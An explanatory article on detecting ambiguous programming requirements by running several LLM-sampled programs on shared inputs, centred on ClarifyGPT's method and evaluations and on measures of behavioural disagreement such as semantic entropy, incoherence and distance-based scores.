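# Disagreement among sampled programs as a signal of ambiguous requirements

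## What is an ambiguous requirement, and why might sampled programs reveal it?

A requirement describes in ordinary language what a program should do. When a requirement could mean two things, a programmer can ask which one is intended. Large language models now write a great deal of code from such requirements, but they seldom ask, and typically settle on one meaning and return a finished program. One family of methods tries to catch this by having the model write the program several times and running the results on the same inputs. If the programs behave differently, the requirement may be unclear, and the user gets a question about the difference. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made this procedure well known.

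### One requirement with two readings

The requirement "find the shared elements from two lists" leaves open whether the result is a set, in which each shared value appears once, or a multiset, in which repeats count. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses almost the same wording to show how a short request can be ambiguous. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,1,3], a program that returns unique elements gives [1] and a program that keeps duplicates gives [1,1]. A reading is an interpretation of the requirement that fixes what the program does, and these two programs follow different readings. The pair ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]) is a distinguishing input because the two programs give different outputs on it. Both programs return [2,3] for ([1,2,3],[2,3,4]), so a user who tried only that pair could not tell which program they had.

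Almost any requirement leaves some questions open. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) points out that a request for the volume of a sphere does not settle what to do with a negative radius, and a request for the n-th term of a sequence does not settle whether n starts at zero or one. Mitsui writes that "a requirement that settled every such question would be the program." The model still has to choose, and the code does not mark where it did. Ordinary testing often misses the choice too. Mitsui had three models write 600 test suites for 40 requirements, each with one known open point, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that distinguished the two readings.

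A gap makes a requirement ambiguous only if it allows two or more plausible readings that lead to different behavior, and deciding which readings are plausible takes judgment. Mitsui threw out draft tasks whose second reading had no basis in practice, such as a reading that reversed the order of equal elements. Nandan and Kumar (2025), in *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, show how close a reading can be to a plain mistake. They asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to find the index of the smallest digit in a string. Its program returned -1 if the string had no digits, and the first position if the smallest digit occurred twice. Nandan and Kumar count both as reasonable assumptions that a programmer should have checked. The program also treated every character in the string as a digit, which they call unreasonable.

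### Vague, incomplete and contradictory requirements

A requirement can allow several readings because it is vague, incomplete or contradictory. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) took clear programming tasks and had GPT-4 rewrite each one with a deliberate flaw, which five reviewers then checked. One original task was to get the n smallest items from a dataset. In the vague version, the task is to get "the smallest of a data group", which could mean one item or several. In the incomplete version, it is to get "items from a dataset", without specifying how many or which. In the contradictory version, it is to get the n smallest items "but return one item only", so a program can satisfy only one half of the sentence.

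Larbi and colleagues call a requirement "ambiguous" only when its wording is vague. In the broader sense, all three tasks are ambiguous, because a programmer could write more than one defensible program for each. The shared-elements requirement is one of the incomplete ones, because its wording is clear enough but it omits how to handle duplicates.

An obvious way to find such flaws is to ask a model whether the requirement is clear. Larbi and colleagues tried this on seven models with 300 original and 300 flawed tasks. The models' Matthews correlation coefficients ranged from -0.1 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but the result helps explain why researchers also looked for a signal in the programs a model writes from a requirement.

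### How one model writes different programs

A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A program written this way is called a sample. Each token drawn affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so an early difference between two samples can carry through the rest of the program.

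Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. With score s and temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to exp(s/T), so a low temperature widens the probability gap between the top-scoring token and the others, and a high one narrows it. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, one leading to a program that returns unique elements and the other to a program that keeps duplicates, and the first scores higher by 1. At temperature 0.8, the second token has a probability of about 22%, and about 92% of ten-sample batches will include it at least once. At 0.2, its probability is 0.7%, and only about 6.5% of batches will include it. At a temperature close to zero, the model writes nearly the same program every time.

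Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 when it had a single attempt at a task, and 0.8 when it had a hundred attempts and only one needed to succeed, because samples were more diverse at the higher temperature. Mu and colleagues also use 0.8 to generate programs for comparison, and 0 for every other step.

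Most differences among sampled programs are irrelevant to whether a requirement is ambiguous. One sample may turn both lists into sets and intersect them, while another loops through the first list and skips values it has already collected. The code is very different, but both programs return unique elements. Comparing the text of programs is therefore a poor way to tell whether they do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap with a reference solution.

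The methods instead run the samples on a set of test inputs. They need no expected outputs, since they only check whether the samples agree. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call two programs P and P′ indistinguishable on a set of test inputs if P(x) = P′(x) for every input x in the set. Samples that are indistinguishable from one another form a behavioral cluster.

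The table applies this to an invented set of ten samples for the shared-elements requirement. (The requirement does not fix the order of the result either; assume that all ten follow the first list.)

| Invented samples | ([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) | ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]) | ([],[1,2]) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six return unique elements | [2,3] | [1] | [] |
| Three keep duplicates | [2,3] | [1,1] | [] |
| One returns unique elements but mishandles empty lists | [2,3] | [1] | crash |

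On the first input alone, all ten samples form one cluster. The second input splits them seven to three, the third splits them nine to one, and all three inputs together give clusters of six, three and one. The cluster of three comes from a second reading of the requirement. The cluster of one comes from a bug, since nobody who asks for shared elements plausibly wants a crash when a list is empty. Under the definition, though, both splits are of the same kind.

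Clusters also depend on the choice of test inputs. Suppose one program keeps every element of the first list that occurs anywhere in the second, and another pairs off copies one for one. Both return [1,1] on ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]), but on ([1,1],[1]) the first returns [1,1] and the second returns [1]. Without an input like ([1,1],[1]), the two programs end up in the same cluster.

### The inference and its two halves

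Mu and colleagues observe that a model usually responds to a clear requirement with programs that differ as text but return the same outputs, and is likely to respond to an unclear one with programs that behave differently. Their example of an unclear requirement is a request to sort a list that does not specify ascending or descending order. They therefore work on the assumption that a requirement needs clarification if the sampled programs behave differently.

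There are plausible reasons to expect sampled programs to reveal an ambiguous requirement. Mu and colleagues compare the samples to people who interpret the same unclear document differently. In Lahiri's account, a model resolves an ambiguity by matching patterns in its training data, without access to what the particular user wants. If a request has two readings and programmers have often implemented both for similar requests, each reading should have a fair share of the probability, and a handful of samples should include both. However, the samples reflect how common each reading was in the training data, which may not match how plausible it is for this user.

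The inference has two halves, and it helps to keep them apart.

The first is that disagreement implies ambiguity, or equivalently, that a clear requirement always yields programs that behave alike. A single coding error can make this false. Suppose the requirement is reworded as "find the shared elements from two lists, each listed once", and nine samples now return unique elements while the tenth still crashes on an empty list. The samples disagree although the wording settles how to handle duplicates, so a method that assumes disagreement implies ambiguity will ask the user about a requirement that was already clear. Coding errors are common enough that other researchers, as Richter and Papadakis note, use the same kind of disagreement to predict whether a program is wrong.

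The second half is that ambiguity implies disagreement, or equivalently that samples which agree came from a clear requirement. This fails when the model favours one reading so strongly that the other doesn't appear in the samples. If the gap between the two scores in the temperature example rises from 1 to 6, the second token appears in roughly one in 180 batches of ten samples at temperature 0.8. In the other batches, all ten programs return unique elements and the method finds a single cluster. If the user wanted duplicates, this is a shared misreading, and they receive the wrong program without being asked a question. If the user wanted unique elements, the ten outputs would look the same but be correct. Richter and Papadakis focused their study on this second half and found that it often fails.

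When the first half fails, the user loses some time but sees the failure happen, whereas nothing in the output shows that the second half has failed.

### Benchmarks and hidden tests

To measure this, researchers need requirements whose intended meaning is known, and most experiments take them from three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers, with three tests each. LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of competition problems, so researchers can pick ones published after a model's training data ends.

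None of these benchmarks comes with a user, so a program counts as what the user wanted if it passes every test. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) separates a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to check the result. In these benchmarks, the requirement describes the task and the tests describe how to check it. Austin and colleagues put the three tests into the prompt alongside the requirement, which reveals part of the intent. Experiments on ambiguity generally hide the tests from the model that writes the code. Even then, HumanEval's descriptions usually contain a few worked examples, which can resolve an ambiguity before any programs are sampled.

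The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled program passes all hidden tests. If c of n samples pass, the estimate for that task is c/n, and a benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

How well this tracks intent depends on the tests. The shared-elements requirement, for example, is a real MBPP task. Hugging Face's *Mostly Basic Python Problems* page lists it in the hand-verified part of the dataset, where Austin and colleagues edited or removed questions until they considered each one unambiguous to a human. The task's three tests use inputs without repeated values and convert every output to a set before comparing. All ten invented samples would pass, including the buggy one, so pass@1 is 1.0 whichever reading the user had in mind. If we add a test with the input ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]) and the expected output [1], the same ten programs score 0.7. If the expected output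 is [1,1], they score 0.3.

Real scores move in the same way. Mu and colleagues report that GPT-4, with no clarification, reached a pass@1 of 70.96% on the hand-verified MBPP tasks with their original tests, and 51.52% on the same requirements with about 100 tests each. Some of the extra failures are surely bugs on unusual inputs, but some may be defensible choices on points the requirement doesn't specify.

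The opposite problem arises when researchers damage a requirement on purpose and keep the original tests. GPT-4's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 73.8% to 45.1% on the incomplete versions that Larbi and colleagues wrote, to 34.8% on the vague ones and to 6.7% on the contradictory ones. At least 95% of its programs still ran without an error in every condition, so a user would have had little warning. The 6.7% figure needs to be interpreted with care, though, because a program can follow a contradictory requirement as closely as possible and still fail tests that expect the original behavior. Hidden tests set a single right answer, but Mitsui points out that an ambiguous requirement may not have one until a person picks it.

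## How does ClarifyGPT decide when to ask and what to ask?

ClarifyGPT is based on the assumption that disagreement among sampled programs implies an ambiguous requirement. Mu and colleagues first described it in October 2023 and published a revised version in 2024. It needs no training of its own. One ordinary chat model writes the test inputs, the sampled programs, the questions and the final program, and conventional code runs the programs and compares their outputs. The shared-elements requirement, with its ten invented samples, illustrates each stage.

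### Writing the test inputs

The model first writes a small set of test inputs from the requirement. Its prompt asks for complex, difficult and corner-case inputs, and includes worked examples that pair other requirements with good test inputs. Mu and colleagues use a model because inputs often have to satisfy a condition that a random generator would rarely meet. One HumanEval problem, for instance, only accepts strings with balanced parentheses. Asking a model for many inputs is slow and expensive, so ClarifyGPT produces the rest by mechanically editing the first ones.

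The editing method, type-aware mutation, comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* by Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), who used it to add many more tests to existing benchmarks. The procedure picks an input at random from a pool and makes one small change that suits the input's data type. The new input joins the pool, so later changes can build on it. This repeats until the pool reaches a preset size.

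| Type of value | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Number | Add or subtract 1 |
| True/false value | Pick true or false at random |
| String | Remove, repeat or replace part of it |
| List | Remove or repeat a random item; insert or replace an item, using a mutated value |
| Tuple or set | Treat it as a list, mutate it and convert it back |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, change its value or add a new entry |

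Suppose the model writes the input ([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) for the shared-elements requirement. One change repeats the 2 in the first list, and a later change repeats the 2 in the second, which gives ([1,2,2,3],[2,2,3,4]). This input distinguishes a program that returns unique elements, which gives [2,3], from one that keeps duplicates, which gives [2,2,3]. ClarifyGPT can therefore detect the ambiguity about duplicates even if none of the model's own inputs contained a repeated value.

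That is useful because the same model writes the inputs and the programs, so the same cases may be missing from both. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) raises a related concern that a model's code may look better on inputs the same model wrote than on inputs from another model. For that reason, its experiments start from the benchmarks' own test inputs.

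Mutation can also produce inputs that the program was never meant to handle. For example, a requirement might be to check whether a number occurs in a sorted list. Two mutations that each add 1 to the first item turn [1,2] into [3,2], which is no longer sorted. If the number to find is 2, a program that scans the whole list finds it, but one that uses binary search misses it. Both programs are correct for sorted lists and the requirement is clear, so their disagreement is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by writing each problem's preconditions as code and discarding inputs that violate them. Mu and colleagues describe no such filter, and a user with a new requirement is unlikely to supply one.

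Mu and colleagues say that ClarifyGPT is unsuitable for code that takes images or files as input, and may be of limited use for code that returns no value. When they added CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real open-source projects, they dropped 67 of its 230 Java tasks because their inputs were not built-in types.

### The decision rule

The model next writes several programs for the requirement at temperature 0.8; Mu and colleagues drew 25 per problem. ClarifyGPT runs every program on every test input. If any two programs give different outputs on even one input, meaning there is more than one behavioral cluster, it flags the requirement as ambiguous and asks the user about it. Otherwise, it returns one of the programs without asking anything.

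ClarifyGPT flags a requirement if any two sampled programs produce different outputs on even one input. The rule has no threshold, so a 24-to-1 split counts the same as a 13-to-12 split. The ten shared-elements samples form three clusters, so ClarifyGPT flags that requirement. The one program that crashes on an empty list would be enough on its own, if a crash counts as an output.

A rule this strict depends heavily on the number of samples. Suppose each sample independently has a 5% chance of containing a bug that shows up on the test inputs. A batch of ten then has a 40% chance of containing at least one such bug, and a batch of 25 has a 72% chance. The same arithmetic applies to a second reading of the requirement that the model adopts 5% of the time. Drawing more samples makes ClarifyGPT more likely to detect a rare reading, but also more likely to ask about a clear requirement because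 of a rare bug.

More test inputs have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues give an example from HumanEval that resembles the shared-elements requirement but asks for the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program passed all of the benchmark's original tests, but its last step turned the sorted list into a set, which does not preserve order. An added test with the items 6, 8 and 1 exposed the mistake. If this program had been one of 25 samples, the added input would have led ClarifyGPT to flag the requirement as ambiguous, even though it specifies how to handle both duplicates and order.

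### From clusters to questions

After flagging a requirement, ClarifyGPT picks one program at random from each cluster and puts these programs in a new prompt with the requirement. It instructs the model to compare what the programs do and work out what makes the requirement unclear before writing questions. Mu and colleagues liken this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each demonstration in the prompt contains a requirement, programs that behave differently and suitable questions.

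For the shared-elements requirement, the prompt would contain three programs. A good question would be "If a value occurs more than once in both lists, should the result repeat it?" The model might also ask what to return for an empty list, because one of the three programs crashes on that input. Only the model's own judgement can prevent that unnecessary question, and the prompt gives it little information to use. The prompt contains one program from each cluster but not the cluster's size, so an interpretation shared by three samples looks no more common than a bug found in one. As Mu and colleagues describe it, the prompt also leaves out the input on which the programs differed, so the model has to find the difference by reading the code.

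Comparing programs can still produce much more focused questions than asking about the requirement in general. Mu and colleagues illustrate this with the MBPP request to sort a list. ChatGPT on its own sorted the list in descending order and failed the tests. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks questions about every requirement, asked five questions and then produced a correct program. One was about the programming language, which was obvious from the task's Python function header. Another was about constraints on the sorting algorithm, which the function's name, comb_sort, indicated. ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending, and it also produced a correct program.

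Needless questions waste time and may also lead to incorrect code. On a well-defined HumanEval task, ChatGPT wrote a correct program without asking any questions, while GPT-Engineer asked three uninformative questions and then wrote an incorrect one. Mu and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt confused the model. These two cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

### From answers to a final program

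ClarifyGPT adds each question and its answer to the end of the docstring (the description at the top of a Python function) without changing the original wording. For the shared-elements requirement, the docstring would contain the original sentence, the question about repeated values, and the user's answer that each value should appear once. The model then writes the final program from this longer description, this time at temperature 0. On ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]), the program should return [1].

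After refining the requirement, ClarifyGPT does not sample new programs to check whether they still disagree. Mitsui points out that it also discards the distinguishing input after using it to produce a question. Running the final program on that input would show whether the program followed the user's answer. Keeping the input would also help if the same open question came up again in a later requirement.

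Most of the extra cost comes from drawing the samples. Using ChatGPT at the prices of the time, Mu and colleagues spent an average of $0.421 per 100 problems on ClarifyGPT, $0.223 on GPT-Engineer and $0.017 on asking the model for a program directly. ClarifyGPT was about 25 times as expensive as asking directly, but cost less than half a cent per problem.

### The study with ten participants

Mu and colleagues first tested ClarifyGPT with human participants and GPT-4 on the 427 problems in MBPP-sanitized, the hand-verified part of MBPP. (The results of both their studies date from 2023, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used.) ClarifyGPT flagged the requirements of 140 problems and wrote an average of 2.85 questions for each. The ten participants were five graduate students, two senior researchers and three industry developers, all with at least three years of Python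 experience. Each answered the questions for 42 problems, so three people covered every flagged problem.

With their answers, GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 70.96% to 80.80% on the original tests. On MBPP-ET, the version with about 100 tests per task, it rose from 51.52% to 60.19%. These are gains of 9.84 and 8.67 percentage points, or roughly 42 and 37 more tasks solved. Mu and colleagues mostly emphasise the relative improvements, 13.87% and 16.83%.

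The revised version of the paper also measures how accurately ClarifyGPT flags ambiguous requirements. The same ten participants labelled all 427 requirements, settling conflicts by majority vote, and judged 141 to be ambiguous. With GPT-4, 88.57% of the requirements that ClarifyGPT flagged were among these 141 (its precision), and it flagged 87.94% of the 141 (its recall), which amounts to 16 false alarms and 17 misses. With ChatGPT, recall was similar (87.23%), but precision fell to 72.35%, with 47 false alarms among 170 flagged requirements. The weaker model presumably made more coding errors, and under the strict rule each visible error triggers a question.

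These figures are impressive for such a simple rule, but the labels may be biased. The people who labelled the requirements had also answered ClarifyGPT's questions, and seeing a question about a requirement may make it look more ambiguous. They found a third of the tasks ambiguous, although Austin and colleagues had judged these tasks unambiguous. ClarifyGPT also did much worse on a different benchmark. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, reran it with four newer models, and only 14% to 20% of its questions matched one that the benchmark's annotators considered necessary.

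The participants also rated the questions from 0 to 2, giving averages of 1.85 for relevance, 1.75 for comprehensiveness and 1.80 for usefulness.

### The study with a simulated user

Human answers are expensive to collect, so Mu and colleagues also had a language model answer the clarifying questions as the user would, based on the requirement and the benchmark's tests with their expected outputs. This let them test two models on four benchmarks. One of these, HumanEval-ET, is a version of HumanEval with about 100 tests per problem.

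| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with ClarifyGPT | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT with ClarifyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 78.86% | 87.80% | 64.63% | 74.39% |
| HumanEval-ET | 70.73% | 78.05% | 57.32% | 64.84% |
| MBPP-sanitized | 70.96% | 78.69% | 65.57% | 74.08% |
| MBPP-ET | 51.52% | 58.47% | 46.68% | 55.58% |
| Average | 68.02% | 75.75% | 58.55% | 67.22% |

The gains are fairly even, at about 7 to 10 points, except on the CoderEval tasks that Mu and colleagues added in the revised version, where each model gains about 5 points. Across all five benchmarks, including CoderEval, the average rises from 62.43% to 69.60% for GPT-4 and from 54.32% to 62.37% for ChatGPT.

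### How much of the gain comes from the tests?

In both studies, the person or model answering the clarifying questions had seen tests of the kind that decided the score. The human participants' questionnaires contained the requirement, the questions and the unit tests with their expected outputs, and participants were told to answer from that information. A user normally knows what they want but has never seen the hidden tests.

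As a result, an answer could include more than the question asked for. If asked whether shared elements should repeat, a participant might reply that the function should return a tuple with each value once. The question wasn't about the return type, but if the tests compare exact outputs, this detail could let a program pass that would otherwise have failed for returning a list. The model that writes the final program would then have information that no ambiguity check had found to be missing.

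The tests can also lack the answer to a question. The shared-elements tests contain no repeated values, so someone using them to answer the question about duplicates would have to guess, and either guess would pass. A sensible question about a real ambiguity would then not raise the score.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) gives a rough estimate of how much the tests alone could help, because it puts them directly into the prompt for the same 427 MBPP tasks. Without tests, a version of GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 67.13%. One test in the prompt raised it to 78.26%, and all of the task's tests raised it to 80.88%. These gains of about 11 and 14 points involved no search for ambiguity and no questions, and both are larger than the 9.84 points that ClarifyGPT gained with human answers. The two papers used different versions of GPT-4 and different prompts, so small differences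 between the figures mean little. Still, information from the tests could clearly account for all of ClarifyGPT's gain, if enough of it reached the model through the answers.

One reason to think this isn't the full explanation is the result on MBPP-ET. Mu and colleagues ran ClarifyGPT on the original MBPP tasks and scored the results on both sets of tests, so the participants had probably not seen most of the larger set, which has about 100 tests per problem. The gain on that set was still 8.67 points. The answers therefore probably did more than help the model pass the three tests that the participants saw, although a general detail such as the return type would help on the larger set too.

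GPT-Engineer received answers from the same kind of simulated user, who had also seen the tests, but it raised GPT-4's average over the four benchmarks by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.7 for ClarifyGPT. A user who has seen the tests is therefore not enough to produce a large gain, and the questions also have to draw out useful information. The comparison can't show whether ClarifyGPT's questions drew out the user's intended reading or other details from the tests.

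Mu and colleagues also divided the results by the participants' labels. Pass@1 on the original tests rose by 83.36% in relative terms for the requirements labelled ambiguous, and only slightly for the others. Together with the overall scores, this implies that GPT-4 alone solved at most about 36% of the ambiguous tasks and at least 88% of the unambiguous ones. So ClarifyGPT directed its questions to the tasks that GPT-4 failed most often. However, the model received answers informed by the tests only for flagged requirements, so the gain would be concentrated there whether it came from resolving ambiguity or from the tests.

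Mu and colleagues acknowledge that an unrealistic simulated user could distort their results. They argue that theirs is a good proxy because its answers led to a score of 78.69% on MBPP-sanitized, close to the 80.80% reached with human answers. But both the simulated user and the human participants had the tests, so the similar scores are little evidence of how either would do without them. An automatic variant that answers questions only from the examples already in the requirement gains far less.

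The ClarifyGPT paper also raises the concern that the models may have seen the benchmarks during training. The first version concluded that ClarifyGPT generalises well, while the revised version says that doubts remain and advises developers to test it before adopting it. Prior exposure could affect the ambiguity check as well as the scores, because a model that has memorised a published solution may reproduce it in every sample. ClarifyGPT would then find one cluster even if the requirement has two readings.

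Neither version includes an experiment that removes only the consistency check. GPT-Engineer has no such check, but it also uses different prompts, so comparing it with ClarifyGPT can't separate the benefit of knowing when to ask from the benefit of asking better questions. A more direct experiment would use ClarifyGPT's prompts to write questions for every requirement, without showing the model any programs that disagree.

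Mu and colleagues varied only one component, the number of demonstrations in the prompts, and it made a large difference. With the simulated user and no demonstrations, GPT-4's average across four benchmarks rose only from 68.02% to 68.59%. It reached 72.14% with one demonstration and 75.75% with three. ChatGPT followed the same pattern, averaging 59.77% with none, 64.07% with one and 67.22% with three. Comparing sampled programs raised the final score very little unless the prompts also demonstrated how to use the result.

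It is hard to tell which demonstrations mattered, because ClarifyGPT uses them to write test inputs, questions and final programs, and the simulated user has its own set. The baseline GPT-4 received only the original requirement, so some of the gain may come from showing the model examples of the coding task. That part is probably small, because GPT-4 averaged 69.78% with three demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning and no questions. Most of the gain more likely comes from better questions, or from giving the simulated user demonstrations of how to turn tests into helpful answers.

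## How is disagreement among programs measured?

ClarifyGPT checks only whether its samples disagree at all. Other methods measure how much they disagree, so a developer can set a threshold for asking a question. Every such measure requires choosing when two programs count as behaving alike and how to combine many comparisons into one number.

### Checking whether two programs behave alike

Two programs are fully equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, because it could then be used to decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. To check whether a program Q finishes, one could choose a program P that always finishes and write a third program that runs Q, discards the result and then does whatever P does. The third program is equivalent to P if and only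 if Q finishes, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also decide whether Q finishes.

Behavioral clustering avoids the problem by grouping programs that produce the same outputs on a finite set of test inputs. Different outputs on one input are enough to prove that two programs differ, but programs in the same cluster may still differ on inputs that weren't tested.

Inputs usually come from type-aware mutation, as in ClarifyGPT. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead takes half of its inputs from fixed rules, which supply values such as zero, -1, a very large number or an empty list. A model writes the other half as examples of typical use. For the shared-elements requirement, the rules would supply the empty list that makes one of the ten invented samples crash, but not two lists with repeated values, so the ambiguity about duplicates would be found only if the model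 wrote such lists.

A comparison also needs a rule for programs that crash or time out. Ren and colleagues count two crashes as agreement if the type of error is the same. They never count two timeouts as agreement, because one program may be stuck in a loop while the other is just slow. This rule is cautious, but it makes two copies of the same slow program appear to disagree.

Mutation can miss a difference that appears only under a narrow condition. If two programs differ only on numbers above 1,000,000, adding 1 to small numbers will rarely reveal the difference. Symbolic execution searches for such inputs directly. It replaces the input with a symbol n, follows each path through the program and records the condition for taking it, such as n > 1,000,000. A solver can then look for a value of n on which the two programs give different results.

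Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used symbolic execution to cluster five programs per problem. They gave their tool, CrossHair, ten seconds to compare each pair, and put the two programs in the same cluster if it found no input that distinguished them. A comparison that timed out therefore counted as agreement. Their algorithm also puts A and C in the same cluster if A matches B and B matches C. If those two comparisons timed out, A and C can share a cluster even though CrossHair found an input that distinguishes them. Larger samples also take much longer to check. Five programs make 10 pairs, but ClarifyGPT's 25 samples would make 300, which could take up to 50 minutes for one requirement if the comparisons run one after another.

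A third option is to ask a language model whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs, as Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) do in *Functional Entropy*. The first program starts a cluster. Each later program joins an existing cluster if the model judges it equivalent to that cluster's representative, and otherwise starts a new one. The programs don't have to be run, so the method also works for database queries and for code whose dependencies are unavailable.

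The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, seldom grouped programs that behaved differently. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs, those in 93% to 97% of clusters with more than one member gave consistent results, though for SQL they could check only whether each query passed or failed. The judge more often separated equivalent programs. It put 10% to 18% of Python programs outside the main cluster for their behavior. The figure for SQL was 42% to 45%, which is an upper limit because queries that pass the same tests may still differ. Under ClarifyGPT's strict rule, each wrong split would trigger an unnecessary question.

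A judge also returns only a verdict, without an input on which the programs differ, so there is less to show the user. Bouchard and colleagues themselves prefer to run the code when good tests and a reliable environment are available.

### Turning clusters into a number

The ten invented samples for the shared-elements requirement form clusters of six, three and one. The simplest measure of disagreement is the number of clusters, here three, but it doesn't account for their sizes.

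Semantic entropy takes the sizes into account. If p_i is the share of samples in cluster i, then

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

For the ten samples, H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero if all ten programs fall in one cluster and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if they all behave differently. A 24-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.17, and a 13-to-12 split has an entropy of 0.69.

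The shares can also be calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to the programs' tokens, instead of by counting samples. When Sharma and David tried both methods with GPT-3.5 on easy LiveCodeBench problems, the correlation between uncertainty and the proportion of tests passed was -0.56 with token probabilities and -0.51 with counting. Counting therefore predicted test results almost as well, and it also works with models whose token probabilities aren't available.

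The formula that Sharma and David print, however, is −Σ log p_i, which omits the weight p_i in front of the logarithm and so gives rare clusters far more influence. In one of their examples, three programs all behave differently and have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The standard formula gives about 0.005 nats, or almost no uncertainty, while theirs gives 7.4 (using base-10 logarithms). If their code follows the printed formula, their correlations are for a measure other than semantic entropy. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) also finds clusters by symbolic execution but uses the standard formula. It then trains small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether the entropy will be high, in one version before the model has written anything. This could save the computation needed for sampling, but without samples there are no differences between programs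 to ask the user about.

A related measure is the chance that two programs, drawn at random with replacement, fall in different clusters. For the ten samples it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. Like entropy, it does not reflect how often programs in different clusters give different outputs. Two programs that differ on one input in a thousand count the same as two that never agree.

Incoherence is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) define it in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, later retitled *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Suppose the input is equally likely to be the pair with duplicates, ([1,1,2],[1,1,3]), or the pair with an empty list, ([],[1,2]). On the first, the ten samples split seven to three, so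 two random draws differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. On the second, they split nine to one, so the probability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Incoherence is the average of the two, 0.30.

This average depends on which inputs are common. Adding ([1,2,3],[2,3,4]) as a third equally likely input, on which all ten programs agree, lowers incoherence to 0.20 but leaves entropy at 0.90. If only one input in a thousand contained duplicates, the disagreement about them would add 0.00042 to the average. Weighting inputs by how common they are is reasonable for estimating how often a program will be wrong, but less so for deciding whether to ask a question, since the user may care a lot about a rare case.

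Averaging also hides how the sampled programs group. Incoherence is 0.18 both when the programs split nine to one on every input and when they split five to five on 36% of inputs and agree on the rest. The first case looks like one faulty program, and the second looks like two competing readings of the requirements. Ren and colleagues object to average agreement in general for the same reason.

### Measures that include distance

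Two methods from 2026 combine the sizes of the clusters with how often they differ. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define the distance d_ij between clusters i and j as their average difference over the test inputs. Two different outputs count as 1, and so does a crash in only one of the programs. If both crash, the difference is 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. From these distances they calculate two scores:

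- Semantic Distance Entropy, or SDE, is Σ p_i p_j d_ij, with each pair of clusters counted once.
- Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy, or DSDE, is Σ p_i d_ci, where c is the cluster of the program that the user would receive.

Over the same two inputs, the cluster of six is at distance 0.5 from each of the other two clusters, which are at distance 1 from each other. SDE is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. DSDE is 0.20 if the user receives one of the six programs that return unique elements, and 0.40 if they receive one of the three that keep duplicates.

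He and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two LiveCodeBench problems. Ten samples split eight to two on each, so both problems have the same entropy. In one, the clusters differed on one of ten inputs, where two programs crashed on a negative number. The first program was correct, and DSDE was 0.02. In the other, which involves pouring water between a glass and a mug, the clusters differed on every input. Both clusters were wrong, and DSDE was 0.80.

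Ren and colleagues build a matrix from the share of inputs on which each pair of programs agrees, then divide it by the number of programs, N. The eigenvalues of the result roughly represent the weights of the separate patterns of behavior. The score is the entropy of the eigenvalues, −Σ λ ln λ, divided by ln N so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the clusters disagree on every input, the eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the programs, and the score is rescaled semantic entropy. Partial agreement between clusters lowers the score. For the ten samples, the eigenvalues are about 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06, and their entropy is 0.73 nats, compared with 0.90 for the clusters alone.

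| Measure | Value for the ten samples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 3 | Cluster sizes and how often clusters differ |
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 nats | How often clusters differ |
| Chance that two draws fall in different clusters | 0.54 | How often clusters differ |
| Incoherence | 0.30 | How the samples group |
| SDE | 0.15 | How the samples group |
| DSDE | 0.20 (if the user receives one of the six) | Differences among the other programs |
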